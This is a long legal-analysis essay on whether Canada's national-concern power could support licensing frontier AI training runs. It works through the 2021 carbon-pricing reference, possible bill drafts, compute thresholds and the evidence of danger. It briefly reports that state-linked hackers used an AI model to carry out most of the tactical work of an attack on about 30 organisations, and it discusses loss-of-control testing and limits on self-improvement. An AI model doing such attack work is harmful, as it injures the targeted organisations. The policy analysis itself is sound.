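# Using Canada's national-concern power to license frontier AI training: the test and its limits

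## How Canada divides law-making power, and why frontier AI has no obvious place in it

Canada's constitution divides the power to make laws between the federal Parliament in Ottawa and the legislatures of ten provinces. A court can strike down a federal statute that intrudes on a provincial subject, even if the statute's aims are sensible. Parliament also holds a general power to make laws for the "peace, order, and good government" of Canada (the POGG power). One part of it, the national-concern branch, covers subjects that by their nature go beyond the interests of the provinces.

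The national-concern branch matters for AI because Parliament may one day want to require a licence to train the most powerful models, and the constitution has no entry for computing or AI. No court has ruled on whether the branch would support such a law. Anyone drafting or litigating one has to argue from the leading authority, a 2021 decision about carbon pricing, and from a short line of older cases about alcohol, aircraft, ocean dumping and nuclear power.

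### Sections 91 and 92

The Constitution Act, 1867, the British statute that created Canada, divides law-making power between Parliament and the provinces. Section 91 lists Parliament's subjects, including trade and commerce, defence, shipping, banking, patents, copyright and criminal law. Section 92 lists the provinces' subjects, including hospitals, municipalities, local works, "property and civil rights in the province" and all matters of a merely local or private nature. The opening words of section 91 also give Parliament the POGG power, which covers all matters that the Act does not assign exclusively to the provinces.

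In 1867 "civil rights" meant private law, the legal relations between people, such as contracts, ownership and liability for injury. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, read the phrase broadly in *Citizens Insurance Company v. Parsons* (1881). It held that Ontario could fix the terms of fire insurance policies, and that Parliament's power over trade and commerce did not extend to the contracts of a particular business within one province. Since then, the regulation of business has fallen by default under property and civil rights, which provinces rely on for employment law, consumer protection, the professions and the sale of securities. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada advised that Parliament could not take over the regulation of the whole securities industry, even though the industry is national in scale.

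Some large subjects, such as the environment, appear on neither the federal nor the provincial list of powers. *The SCC says climate change is real* (2021), a commentary by the law firm Fasken, traces the courts' long struggle over environmental statutes to that omission, which has left judges to ask what balance of federal and provincial power the constitution requires. AI is also on neither list, and it has no body of case law.

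### How a court decides who may pass a law

Judges review a disputed statute in two stages. They first identify its matter, or pith and substance, which is the subject the law is really about. They look at the law's purpose, using its text, its preamble and what ministers told Parliament, and at its legal and practical effects. They then classify the matter by assigning it to an entry in section 91 or section 92, or to the POGG power.

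The *Margarine Reference* (1949) shows that the federal government can lose at the first stage, when judges describe a law differently from the lawyers defending it. Parliament had banned the manufacture, import and sale of margarine, and federal lawyers defended the ban as criminal law. The Supreme Court found that margarine posed no danger to health and that the ban existed to protect dairy farmers from competition. A law that shields one local trade from another deals with property and civil rights, a provincial matter, so the Court struck down the ban on manufacture and sale and upheld only the ban on imports.

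A federal or provincial statute can incidentally affect subjects assigned to the other level of government and still be valid, provided its main thrust falls within the powers of the level that enacted it. Under the double aspect doctrine, both levels may sometimes regulate the same conduct, each under its own powers. Drunk driving is the standard example. A province may suspend the driver's licence to keep its roads safe, and Parliament may make the same act a crime.

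When valid federal and provincial laws conflict, the federal law prevails under the rule of paramountcy. A conflict exists if nobody can obey both laws at once, or if the provincial law frustrates the purpose of the federal one. The provincial law remains valid but has no effect to the extent of the conflict. Courts are reluctant to find conflicts. In *Rothmans, Benson & Hedges v. Saskatchewan* (2005), a federal act let shops display tobacco, and Saskatchewan forbade displays wherever minors could enter. The Supreme Court upheld both laws because a shopkeeper could comply with both by keeping minors out or putting the tobacco away.

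Paramountcy explains why provinces contest federal jurisdiction even when they like the policy. Once a court accepts a matter as federal, any later provincial law on the same subject gives way where it conflicts with a law Parliament enacts.

### What a licence to train would regulate

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run enormous quantities of text, code and images through the network and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to bring its predictions closer to the real data. Further rounds reward the model for answering well or finishing tasks. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time, and developers usually build one by using very large amounts of computation.

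Lawmakers can base rules on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which triggers extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. A run of that size takes a large data centre and a great deal of electricity, so a regulator might be able to find it.

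A licensing requirement would forbid anyone to start a training run above a stated threshold without permission. Before granting it, a regulator would want to know how the developer will protect the model from theft, how it will test for dangerous abilities during training, and what results would make it stop. Under the Nuclear Safety and Control Act, Canada already requires a licence from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission to build or operate a nuclear plant.

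Most rules that now affect AI in Canada apply after training, when a company sells or uses a product. At a press conference in Vancouver on November 10, 2026, Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, gave the example of medical devices, which need approval before a company can release them. He admitted that matters are less settled at the frontier, as Jäger (2026) reported in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*. Product rules leave a gap because they do not cover models that developers keep in-house, and the most capable models are often unreleased, as Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*.

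A training licence is hard to classify as federal or provincial. The facts of a training run look provincial: a company signs contracts for chips and power, occupies a building in one province, and employs engineers there, mostly under provincial labour law. But the reasons for licensing it reach further, because a stolen model, or one that helps someone mount a cyberattack, could injure people far from where it was trained. The federal powers over criminal law, trade and commerce, and defence would each cover part of this, but no entry in section 91 plainly covers all of it.

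Much also depends on how a federal AI bill is drafted. A bill that regulates the safety of AI systems in general would reach software that screens job applicants, prices insurance or helps a hospital decide whom to treat first. Provinces already govern nearly all of those relationships. Quebec's private-sector privacy statute, for example, requires a business to tell people when it makes a decision about them by exclusively automated means. Such a broad bill looks like regulation of property and civil rights, a provincial matter, on a very large scale. A narrower bill could leave those uses alone and require a licence only for training above a compute threshold, to prevent grave harm across provincial borders. Of the two, only the narrower bill has a serious claim to the POGG power.

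### Gaps, emergencies and national concerns

Courts have divided the POGG power into three branches, with different conditions and different consequences.

The gap branch gives Parliament power over subjects that the drafters of the 1867 Act left out. Section 92, for instance, lets provinces incorporate companies "with provincial objects", but the Act has no matching entry for companies with wider objects, so that power falls to Parliament. AI does not fall under this branch merely because nobody in 1867 had heard of it. The provincial power over property and civil rights is wide enough to cover most new industries, and it has done so for a century and a half.

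The emergency branch lets Parliament override provincial powers, but only temporarily. The Supreme Court relied on it in the *Anti-Inflation Reference* (1976) to uphold temporary federal wage and price controls. An ongoing licensing requirement for AI training fits this branch poorly, unless Parliament is responding to a particular crisis.

The national-concern branch requires no emergency and its effect is permanent, so it is both the most useful branch for a licensing regime and the one that provinces most resist. Its modern form dates from *Ontario v. Canada Temperance Federation* (1946), in which the Privy Council upheld a federal statute that let local districts vote to ban the sale of alcohol. Viscount Simon wrote that Parliament may act where a subject goes beyond provincial interests and must "from its inherent nature be the concern of the Dominion as ...". The Supreme Court applied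 the idea to aeronautics in 1952 and to the planning of the national capital region in 1966. In the 1976 inflation case, Justice Beetz, with majority support on this point, refused to extend it to inflation because the subject was so diffuse that it would have taken in much of what provinces do. In *R. v. Crown Zellerbach* (1988), the court accepted marine pollution as a national concern by four votes to three and made the provinces' inability to deal with a problem part of the inquiry. It added nuclear power in 1993, then made little use of the branch until the carbon-pricing case.

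### The 2021 carbon-pricing reference

Parliament passed the Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act in 2018 to help meet Canada's commitments under the Paris Agreement. The Supreme Court of Canada described the Act's design in *Canada Supreme Court Reports* (2021). Part 1 imposed a charge on fuel, payable by producers, distributors and importers. Part 2 created a separate pricing scheme for large industrial emitters. Part 3 allowed the federal cabinet to apply provincial emissions law to federal undertakings and lands, and Part 4 required an annual report to Parliament. Parts 1 and 2, the main provisions, were a backstop that applied only in provinces and territories whose own carbon pricing fell short of the federal minimum.

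Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta objected, and each sent the question to its own court of appeal as a reference. In a reference, a government asks a court for an advisory opinion without an ordinary lawsuit. These opinions are not formally binding, but according to the Climate Litigation wiki's *Reference re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act*, no government has ever ignored one. The provinces argued that they had authority over natural resources and had their own climate policies, suited to their circumstances. Ottawa answered that it may act on problems of national scope, and that the Act only set a floor.

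The three appeal courts disagreed about the Act. Saskatchewan's upheld it by three judges to two and Ontario's by four to one, while Alberta's found it unconstitutional by four to one. British Columbia, which had intervened in Alberta to support the federal law, appealed the Alberta ruling. The provinces were therefore divided too, and they might not take a common position on AI either.

The Supreme Court heard the three appeals together in September 2020 and upheld the Act on March 25, 2021, by six to three. Chief Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, defined the Act's matter narrowly as setting minimum national standards of price stringency to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, rather than as the environment or greenhouse gases in general. The court's plain-language summary, *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021), describes the national-concern doctrine as well established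 but rarely applied, with strict limits that protect provincial autonomy.

The dissents matter to anyone drafting an AI statute because they object to different things. Justice Rowe treated national concern as a residual power of last resort, and he and Justice Brown, who endorsed each other's reasons, found that Parliament had no authority to pass the Act at all. Justice Côté was much closer to the majority. *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test*, a comment in the *Energy Regulation Quarterly*, stresses that she accepted the Chief Justice's formulation of the test. She objected to the drafting, which in her view left the federal cabinet too free to decide by regulation how far the Act would reach. Seven of the nine judges therefore agreed on the test, but a judge who accepts it could still reject a future bill solely because it delegates power carelessly. The 2021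 vote predicts little else, because Justices Abella, Moldaver and Brown have since left the court.

The policy itself has partly gone. The government of Prime Minister Mark Carney stopped the consumer fuel charge from April 1, 2025. The ruling on Parliament's power did not depend on the charge remaining in force, and the test still governs:

1. On the threshold question, the federal government must show by evidence that the matter is of sufficient concern to the whole country to deserve consideration under the doctrine.
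2. The matter must have singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility, meaning that it is specific and identifiable, differs in kind from provincial matters, and is one that the provinces are unable to deal with.
3. The scale of impact must be acceptable, so that the intrusion on provincial autonomy is justified when the court weighs it against the harm of leaving Parliament unable to act.

### Federal AI policy in December 2026

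Ottawa has tried once to pass a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have placed duties on the businesses responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. Its drafters based it on international and interprovincial trade, not national concern, and it was much closer to the broad draft than to the narrow one. The bill died on January 6, 2025, when the Governor General ended the parliamentary session on Prime Minister Trudeau's advice.

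The present government has not revived the failed legislation. On June 4, 2026 it published a strategy called "AI for All", which Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* describes as helping to fill the void that legislation left. The strategy document, the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, commits to new privacy and online safety laws, a certification programme to help people recognise trustworthy AI products, and $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies emerging risks and evaluates models. On frontier AI, the government promises to work with the leading companies and international partners against cyber and national security threats. The strategy proposes no general AI statute and no licence to train. It also reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity,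 so a lack of public worry does not explain the omission.

The bill that comes closest to regulating AI directly is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on June 10, 2026. It would enact a Digital Safety Act and set up a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. Most of the bill concerns social media, but it also covers chatbots, and Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) counts it among the first Canadian statutes that would place direct safety duties on their operators. According to the Government of Canada's summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, operators would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, such as material that induces a child to self-harm, or behaves harmfully in other ways. They would also need emergency measures for users in crisis and would have to publish safety plans. These duties apply to running a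 service for the public, so a company could train a model of any size without falling under the bill, as long as it did not offer the result as a chatbot.

Second reading began on October 21. In *Regulator First, Rules Later*, Geist (2026) criticised the bill for leaving roughly 50 key decisions to cabinet and to a commission that does not yet exist. His criticism was about policy, but a national-concern statute drafted the same way would face Justice Côté's objection of 2021. By December 5 the bill was before the heritage committee of the House of Commons, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca predicts in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) that the government's majority will decide which amendments pass. It also reports that a doctor from Toronto's children's hospital urged the committee to combine the bill with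 education about the online world and better access to mental health care, both largely provincial subjects.

Ministers have grown more outspoken about frontier models over the autumn but have not proposed licensing them. On September 16 Solomon promised a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). Six days later Canada joined 19 other countries at the United Nations in calling for stronger oversight of AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). In Vancouver in November Solomon called the "alignment problem", the risk that a system does something other than what its makers intended, a real concern. On December 1 *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 2026) reported interest across parties in a standing committee on AI.

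Ottawa has responded to frontier risk mostly with money and diplomacy. Besides the $50 million for the institute, Jäger reports that Canada and Germany have put $150 million into a project by Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to build an AI that by design cannot "go rogue". Because this spending doesn't require anyone to do anything, the government hasn't had to test the limits of sections 91 and 92. A licensing requirement would compel developers to get permission before training or face penalties.

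The diplomatic effort centres on a proposed Technology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which governments coordinate on banking risk. Countries would use it to cooperate on testing models, reporting incidents and deciding on release. Solomon told reporters on December 3 that such a body must be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Even if the talks produced a treaty requiring each country to license frontier training, Parliament would still need a separate constitutional power to implement it, because the Privy Council held in the *Labour Conventions* case (1937) that signing a treaty gives Ottawa no new authority over provincial subjects.

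## Define the matter the law is about

Since a treaty would not supply the missing power, federal lawyers would have to defend a licensing statute on its own content, and a judge would first ask what the statute is really about. In the carbon-pricing reference, the majority and Justice Brown answered this question differently, which largely explains why the majority upheld the Act and he would have struck it down.

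### How judges find the main thrust

In the carbon-pricing reference, the Supreme Court of Canada distinguished intrinsic evidence of a law's purpose, which comes from the statute itself, from extrinsic evidence, such as policy papers and testimony to parliamentary committees. It also distinguished a statute's legal effects, which are its direct changes to people's rights and liabilities, from its practical effects, which are the other results of its operation.

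*Yes the federal government can put a price on greenhouse gas emissions* (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2021) explains that the majority started with the Act's own words. The long title described an act to mitigate climate change "through the pan-Canadian application of pricing mechanisms", and Chief Justice Wagner reasoned from it that Parliament's subject was carbon pricing, which is narrower than emissions. The preamble helped him identify the "mischief", meaning the problem Parliament wanted to cure, which was the harm that follows when some provinces have a weak carbon price or none. He then checked this reading against evidence outside the statute. Federal policy papers from 2016 had proposed a national benchmark that left provinces free to design their own systems, and the environment minister, her parliamentary secretary and two senior officials had all described the bill as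 being about carbon pricing. He warned that a law's purpose is Parliament's and not that of individual members, but he still relied on their remarks.

The legal effects supported the same conclusion. The Act made emitters pay for their greenhouse gas (GHG) emissions, but did not forbid anyone to emit or tell a factory how to operate. The Court gave the practical effects little weight because the Act was new. It thought it unwise to predict the economic consequences, and it did not see it as its job to judge how well the policy would work. A licensing law for AI would probably also reach the courts early, perhaps through a reference before it took effect. A judge would then have little evidence beyond the law's text and the government's documents about it.

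Judges must also describe the matter precisely, because a vague label such as "health" or "the environment" fits federal and provincial powers equally well and can exaggerate how far a law intrudes. The description must be accurate too, so a judge cannot uphold a sweeping statute by presenting it as a modest one. Judges must settle the description before they look at the lists of powers, so that the result they want does not shape it. A clause declaring that a bill deals with a matter of national concern would therefore do little for the government.

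A harder question is whether the description may include the method a legislature chose. Ontario argued that it may not, relying on *Ward v. Canada* (2002), which concerned a federal ban on selling, trading or bartering the pelts of young seals. The Court had warned in that case against confusing a law's purpose with its means. Justice Brown drew a different lesson from *Ward*. He wrote that calling the measure a ban on trade in baby seals is accurate but insufficient, because the same ban could be a provincial rule about property or a federal rule to keep the seal fishery viable. A judge therefore has to know both what the law does and why.

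The Chief Justice agreed that the definition of a law's matter can include its means. In some laws the method is so central that the main thrust is to reach a result in a particular way, and he found examples among the older national-concern cases. In *Crown Zellerbach* the Court had defined the matter as controlling marine pollution by controlling dumping at sea, although Justice La Forest pointed out in dissent that pollution also reaches the sea through rivers and the air. Similarly, Parliament could try to reduce the dangers of frontier models through liability rules, tests before release or controls on chip exports. If a statute did none of this and only licensed large training runs, there would be a fair argument for including the licence in the definition of its matter.

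### One carbon statute, two descriptions

The courts and parties in the carbon case proposed three kinds of description for the Act: the regulation of GHG emissions; minimum national standards to reduce GHG emissions; and, the majority's choice, "minimum national standards of GHG price stringency to reduce GHG emissions". The main limit is in the words "price stringency", which let Parliament decide only how demanding a carbon price had to be. Without them, it could have set national standards for building codes, vehicles, farms and power stations.

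Justice Brown also thought "regulating GHG emissions" too broad, since virtually every human activity produces them. He described the Act's two parts separately. Part 1 reduced emissions by raising the cost of fuel. Part 2 reduced them by pricing emissions in a way that distinguished among industries by how much they emitted and how exposed they were to foreign trade. Under Part 2 the cabinet set a separate standard for each product, from bitumen to potash to pulp, and he took this as a sign that the government was also trying to keep particular industries competitive.

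So far the two sides were not very far apart. But a national-concern case also requires the court to define the matter over which Parliament will hold a permanent power. The majority defined it in the same words it had used for the Act, while Justice Brown defined it as "the reduction of GHG emissions". *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test* explains that a broader matter gives Ottawa more room to interfere with the provinces, which makes the statute easier to find unconstitutional. Under Brown's definition, upholding the Act would have given Parliament a claim to regulate heating, driving, farming and manufacturing. Under the majority's, upholding the same Act gave Parliament power over one policy instrument. Federal lawyers defending an AI licence should therefore expect to argue over how to describe both the bill and the matter, because a judge could accept that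 a bill merely licenses large training runs and still hold that the matter behind it is AI safety.

They should also expect a fight over the word "minimum". Justice Brown called "minimum national standards" an artifice that added nothing. The Chief Justice replied that the phrase described how the Act worked, because it held every province to the same minimum outcome at all times, whereas the securities bill that the Court rejected in 2011 had let provinces opt in. *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test* defends the majority on most points but calls "standards" inaccurate, because the Act put a price on emissions and set no standards for provincial policies. Justice Côté accepted the majority's matter but held that the Act fell outside it, because the Act gave the cabinet discretion and set no minimum standards itself. A drafter who borrows the majority's phrase has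 to write clauses that match it.

### Four ways to describe an AI law

The widest description of the matter is "artificial intelligence". If a court accepted it, Parliament could regulate anything that involves AI, from chatbots to crop-spraying drones, without having to litigate the point again. For that reason, no court is likely to accept it. The description names a technology rather than a problem that Parliament wants to solve. Like "health" and "the environment", it includes subjects that fall under nearly every head of power in sections 91 and 92.

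"The safety of AI systems" at least supplies a purpose, and most voters and ministers would probably choose this description. It would let Ottawa deal with harms people already face, such as biased hiring software, but nearly all of these harms arise in settings that provinces already govern. Justice Brown's objection about GHG emissions also applies here, and it grows stronger each year as businesses use AI in more of their work.

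If a court described the law as being about "the development of frontier models", the subject would be much narrower. Only a handful of companies build such models, and the hiring program would no longer be covered. But the difficulty from *Ward* remains, because the phrase names an activity without a reason for regulating it. That leaves only the provincial side of a training run (its contracts, premises and staff). A judge could then read the law as a federal takeover of one industry's affairs, which the Privy Council was already refusing to allow for insurance in 1881.

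The narrowest description is "minimum standards for training above a compute threshold, to prevent grave harm across provincial borders". Like the majority's wording in 2021, it states what the law does and why. Provinces would keep control of every smaller model and of every use of a large one. Parliament would have no say over release, or over developers who reached similar abilities with less computation, for example by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one). The law would also be open to the objection that a number of operations marks no real difference in kind.

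The word "minimum" would also have to be accurate. Under the carbon Act, a province could meet the federal floor with a system of its own design. A training licence that displaced all provincial rules would set the only standard, so it would not be a minimum. The simplest fix is to let provinces impose stricter rules on top of the federal licence. Whether an equivalent provincial licence should replace the federal one altogether is a question about provincial autonomy, and the carbon Act's backstop is one answer to it.

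### The broad draft and the narrow draft

A drafter in Ottawa would not have to invent the conditions of a licence. The most detailed recent proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and set out five principles for legislation that would check and slow it. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, they are:

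- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or put one to work internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside testers whom they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, where a system escapes its developers' direction. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal use, under a defined administrative process.
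- Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successor.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei has a stake in his outline because such a law would regulate the company he runs, but he offers some evidence that developers could work under it. Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on stronger ones. The company also moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy.

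In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would also override state AI laws. A Canadian drafter should leave out a similar provision, because it would undercut any claim that the law sets a minimum.

California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in December. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, describe it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). By their account, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may spend on frontier research. For a period after a model's weights last changed, those developers also could not use the model internally to automate that research. The bill would apply to companies that spent more than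 $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

The two invented bills below put this material into clauses. Their penalties come from Bill C-34, which, according to Osler, sets administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater, and penalties of up to $20 million or 5% for offences.

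| Clause | Broad draft | Narrow draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To make AI systems in Canada safe, fair and trustworthy | To prevent the theft, misuse or loss of control of models trained above the threshold from causing grave harm outside the province of training |
| Who needs a licence | Any business that develops, sells or uses a high-impact AI system | A developer who directs a training run on computers in Canada |
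| Trigger | A list of high-impact uses, such as hiring, lending and health care, which cabinet may extend | More than 10^26 operations, adding together all runs that contribute to one model |
| Conditions | Risk assessment, bias testing, explanations for people affected, human review of decisions | Risk assessment before training, security for the weights, tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers, access for evaluators, reports of incidents at the developer, a waiting period before the model helps to build a successor |
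| Refusal | The minister may refuse a licence in the public interest | The regulator may refuse only on evidence of a serious risk of grave harm beyond the province that no condition would remove, with written reasons and a right of appeal |
| Penalties | Administrative penalties and offences on the scale of Bill C-34 | The same, with a power to order a run to stop |
| Provincial rules | Federal rules replace them | Provinces may add stricter ones |

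The narrow draft deliberately omits two features of the sources it draws on. It leaves out SB 27's spending test because a rule that selects companies by budget looks more like regulation of big business than a rule that targets a dangerous activity does. It also leaves out Amodei's fifth principle, a limit on how fast a whole industry may improve. Such a limit resembles a production quota, and a judge could reasonably call it economic management.

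### Counting the operations

The trigger in the narrow draft is a quantity that a developer can estimate before training starts:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a company plans to use 50,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run comes to 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The run needs a licence and would pass the threshold on the 58th day.

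These inputs are round assumptions, and small changes in them matter. At 25% utilisation, the same run comes to about 9.7 × 10^25 and would not be covered. Splitting the original run into two of 45 days would give two totals of about 7.8 × 10^25, which is why the narrow draft adds together all runs that contribute to one model. The statute also has to define an operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is rated at about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, so a company's total depends on which it uses and how the law counts them. The number of chips and days would appear in the application, but the regulator could confirm utilisation only from the developer's logs.

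By the same calculation, a university with 1,000 such chips at the same utilisation would need almost eight years to reach 10^26, so the law would not affect it. This helps the government on legal effects, because it can tell a judge that the Act changes the obligations of only a few developers.

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, though. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from struggling with a single line of code to producing most of the code at the large AI companies. A law that could not adjust its threshold might soon miss the models that matter. But if cabinet could set the threshold wherever it liked, it could set it low enough to catch ordinary software, and a judge might fairly describe the Act as a law about AI in general.

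The majority addressed a similar worry in 2021, when it held that cabinet could not use its powers under the carbon Act to list a fuel that emits no greenhouse gases when burned, because any regulation had to serve the Act's purpose and the courts could review it. An AI bill should state such limits explicitly. For example, it could let cabinet move the threshold only on published evidence that models trained at the new level could cause grave harm across provincial borders, and never below 10^25.

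### How a purpose clause or a licence condition can change the description

A court can describe a law broadly even if its trigger is narrow. If the narrow draft kept its threshold but opened by promising to build public trust in AI and strengthen Canada's technology sector, a judge looking for the mischief the law targets would find a concern about markets. The judge might then treat the licence as industrial policy, much as the Court treated the margarine ban as protection for dairy farmers. The purpose clause in the table instead lists three routes to harm and where the harm would fall. The licence conditions match those routes, with security for the weights addressing theft, the tests addressing misuse, and the waiting period addressing loss of control. If they did not match, a province could argue that the stated purpose was a disguise, which lawyers call colourability.

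What ministers say about the licence would also matter, as would the other measures in the same bill. The Government of Canada justifies Bill C-34 partly by the danger that chatbots reinforce harmful behaviour in their users. If the government added a training licence to a similar bill to save parliamentary time, many of the speeches in the debates would be about children and screens, and provincial lawyers would quote them to argue that the licence was another consumer-protection measure.

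Licence conditions can undermine a narrow definition of the matter more than speeches can, because they change the law's legal effects. Suppose the regulator issued a licence on condition that no customer use the model to reject a job applicant without human review. The developer would have to write this into its contracts, and every employer using the model, in every province, would then be subject to a federal hiring rule. One such condition might survive, because courts sometimes uphold a provision that intrudes on provincial jurisdiction if it is well integrated into a valid scheme. They can also strike out a single clause and leave the rest in force. With a dozen such conditions, covering lenders, insurers and hospitals, the threshold would do little more than select which software to regulate, and "the safety of AI systems" would again be the accurate description of the matter.

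Amodei's proposals fall on both sides of this line. A power to block commercial releases concerns dealings between a company and its customers, so it would move the law towards product regulation. Control over internal use is closer to the core of the narrow draft, because the danger can arise before anyone outside the company has used the model. But internal use is not strictly training, so a careful bill would define control over it as a condition of the training licence.

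A drafter could screen each condition by asking whether the regulator can check it at the developer without investigating anyone else. Risk assessments, security, testing, evaluators' access and the waiting period all pass. Incident reports pass only if, as in the narrow draft, they cover events at the developer and exclude what goes wrong at a bank or a clinic. If the bill also lets cabinet add conditions by regulation, the statute has to apply the same limit to them. Justices Brown and Rowe judged the carbon Act partly by what cabinet might do under it, and the majority responded by citing the limits in the Act's text.

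## Build the evidence and show that the matter concerns the whole country

Once a judge has settled what the licensing law is about, the federal government must prove every step of the national-concern test to show that the subject belongs to Parliament. The Supreme Court of Canada took this rule from its 2011 securities reference, where it required evidence, "not mere conjecture", for the federal argument that securities trading had grown from a local business into a national one. A province that opposes an AI licence can therefore win by showing that Ottawa has failed to prove one step, without having to prove that frontier models are safe.

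The emergency branch requires less proof. In the *Anti-Inflation Reference*, Chief Justice Laskin asked only whether Parliament had a rational basis for believing that the country faced an economic crisis. Justice Ritchie, who also voted to uphold the controls, would have overruled Parliament's judgment only on very clear evidence from the challengers. Courts have good reason to ask for more proof of a national concern, because it gives Parliament a permanent power.

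Most of the evidence is written. Officials and scientists swear affidavits, and governments attach studies, statistics and treaties. Opposing lawyers can question the people who swore the affidavits, usually outside the courtroom. Judges accept this material because they need general facts about science or society that no witness could have observed firsthand.

### The threshold question

Chief Justice Wagner called the first step of the test "a common-sense inquiry" into the national importance of the matter. Earlier judges had often begun by remarking on that importance, but the 2021 judgment was the first to make it a separate step. He wanted it to stop governments from invoking the doctrine too lightly and to give context for the harder steps that follow.

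Passing the threshold does not by itself give Parliament power. Hospitals matter to every Canadian, but section 92 assigns them to the provinces. The Chief Justice said expressly that Ottawa does not gain power over a field just because it is important.

New evidence about an old activity can help Ottawa show national concern, but proving that AI is new would not, since many new developments are local. Uranium mining looked like an ordinary provincial resource industry until the discovery of atomic energy changed what people knew about uranium. Federal lawyers could similarly argue that a data centre is an ordinary building with ordinary contracts, but that evidence about the models trained inside has changed what people know about the activity.

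### What Ottawa proved in 2021

The carbon-pricing record was unusually strong. All the parties, including the provinces challenging the Act, agreed that climate change is real, that human emissions cause it and that it gravely threatens humanity's future, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary. The Chief Justice wrote that this agreed threat, on its own, gave some assurance that Ottawa was not using the national-concern doctrine lightly.

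The Court's majority still needed evidence about pricing, because the matter before it was carbon pricing, not climate change. Some of that evidence came from the provinces. In the Vancouver Declaration of 2016, they had all joined Ottawa in committing to include carbon pricing in the national climate effort. A joint working group then reported that many experts saw pricing as a necessary tool for cutting emissions efficiently. Every province supported that report at the time, and the majority relied on it even though several provinces had since turned against the federal scheme.

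The rest of the evidence came from the World Bank, the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which all regarded carbon pricing as a critical measure. IMF staff explained in a paper that no single firm or household noticeably affects the climate, but together they have a huge effect, so a price is needed to make them take into account the damage they cause. With this evidence, the matter "readily" passed the threshold.

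Under the majority's reasoning, a narrow definition succeeds partly because it includes the licence, so the evidence for the narrow draft has to cover the licence as well. Proof that frontier models are dangerous would play the same role as the agreed science of climate change. To match the consensus on carbon pricing, Ottawa would also need to prove that licensing large training runs is an important way to reduce the danger. It could avoid that burden by defining the matter as the danger itself, but then it would be defending "the safety of AI systems" again.

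### The evidence that frontier AI is dangerous

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the nearest thing to a scientific consensus document. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers. According to the report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A court would probably give the report considerable weight, but it makes no policy recommendations, so it cannot show that a licence is needed.

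Developers have supplied some of the most specific evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the security around its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with an agent that could carry out tasks on the web. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to target about 30 organisations, and that the model had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

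Companies have some reason to exaggerate, since a warning about a product's power also advertises it and strict rules can burden smaller rivals, but few firms gain customers by saying that their product might help someone build a weapon. The larger weakness in this evidence is that a company that "could not rule out" a danger has not found that one exists. The 2021 majority accepted that a serious risk of future harm can count, but the provinces would argue that failing to rule out a risk does not prove that a serious one exists.

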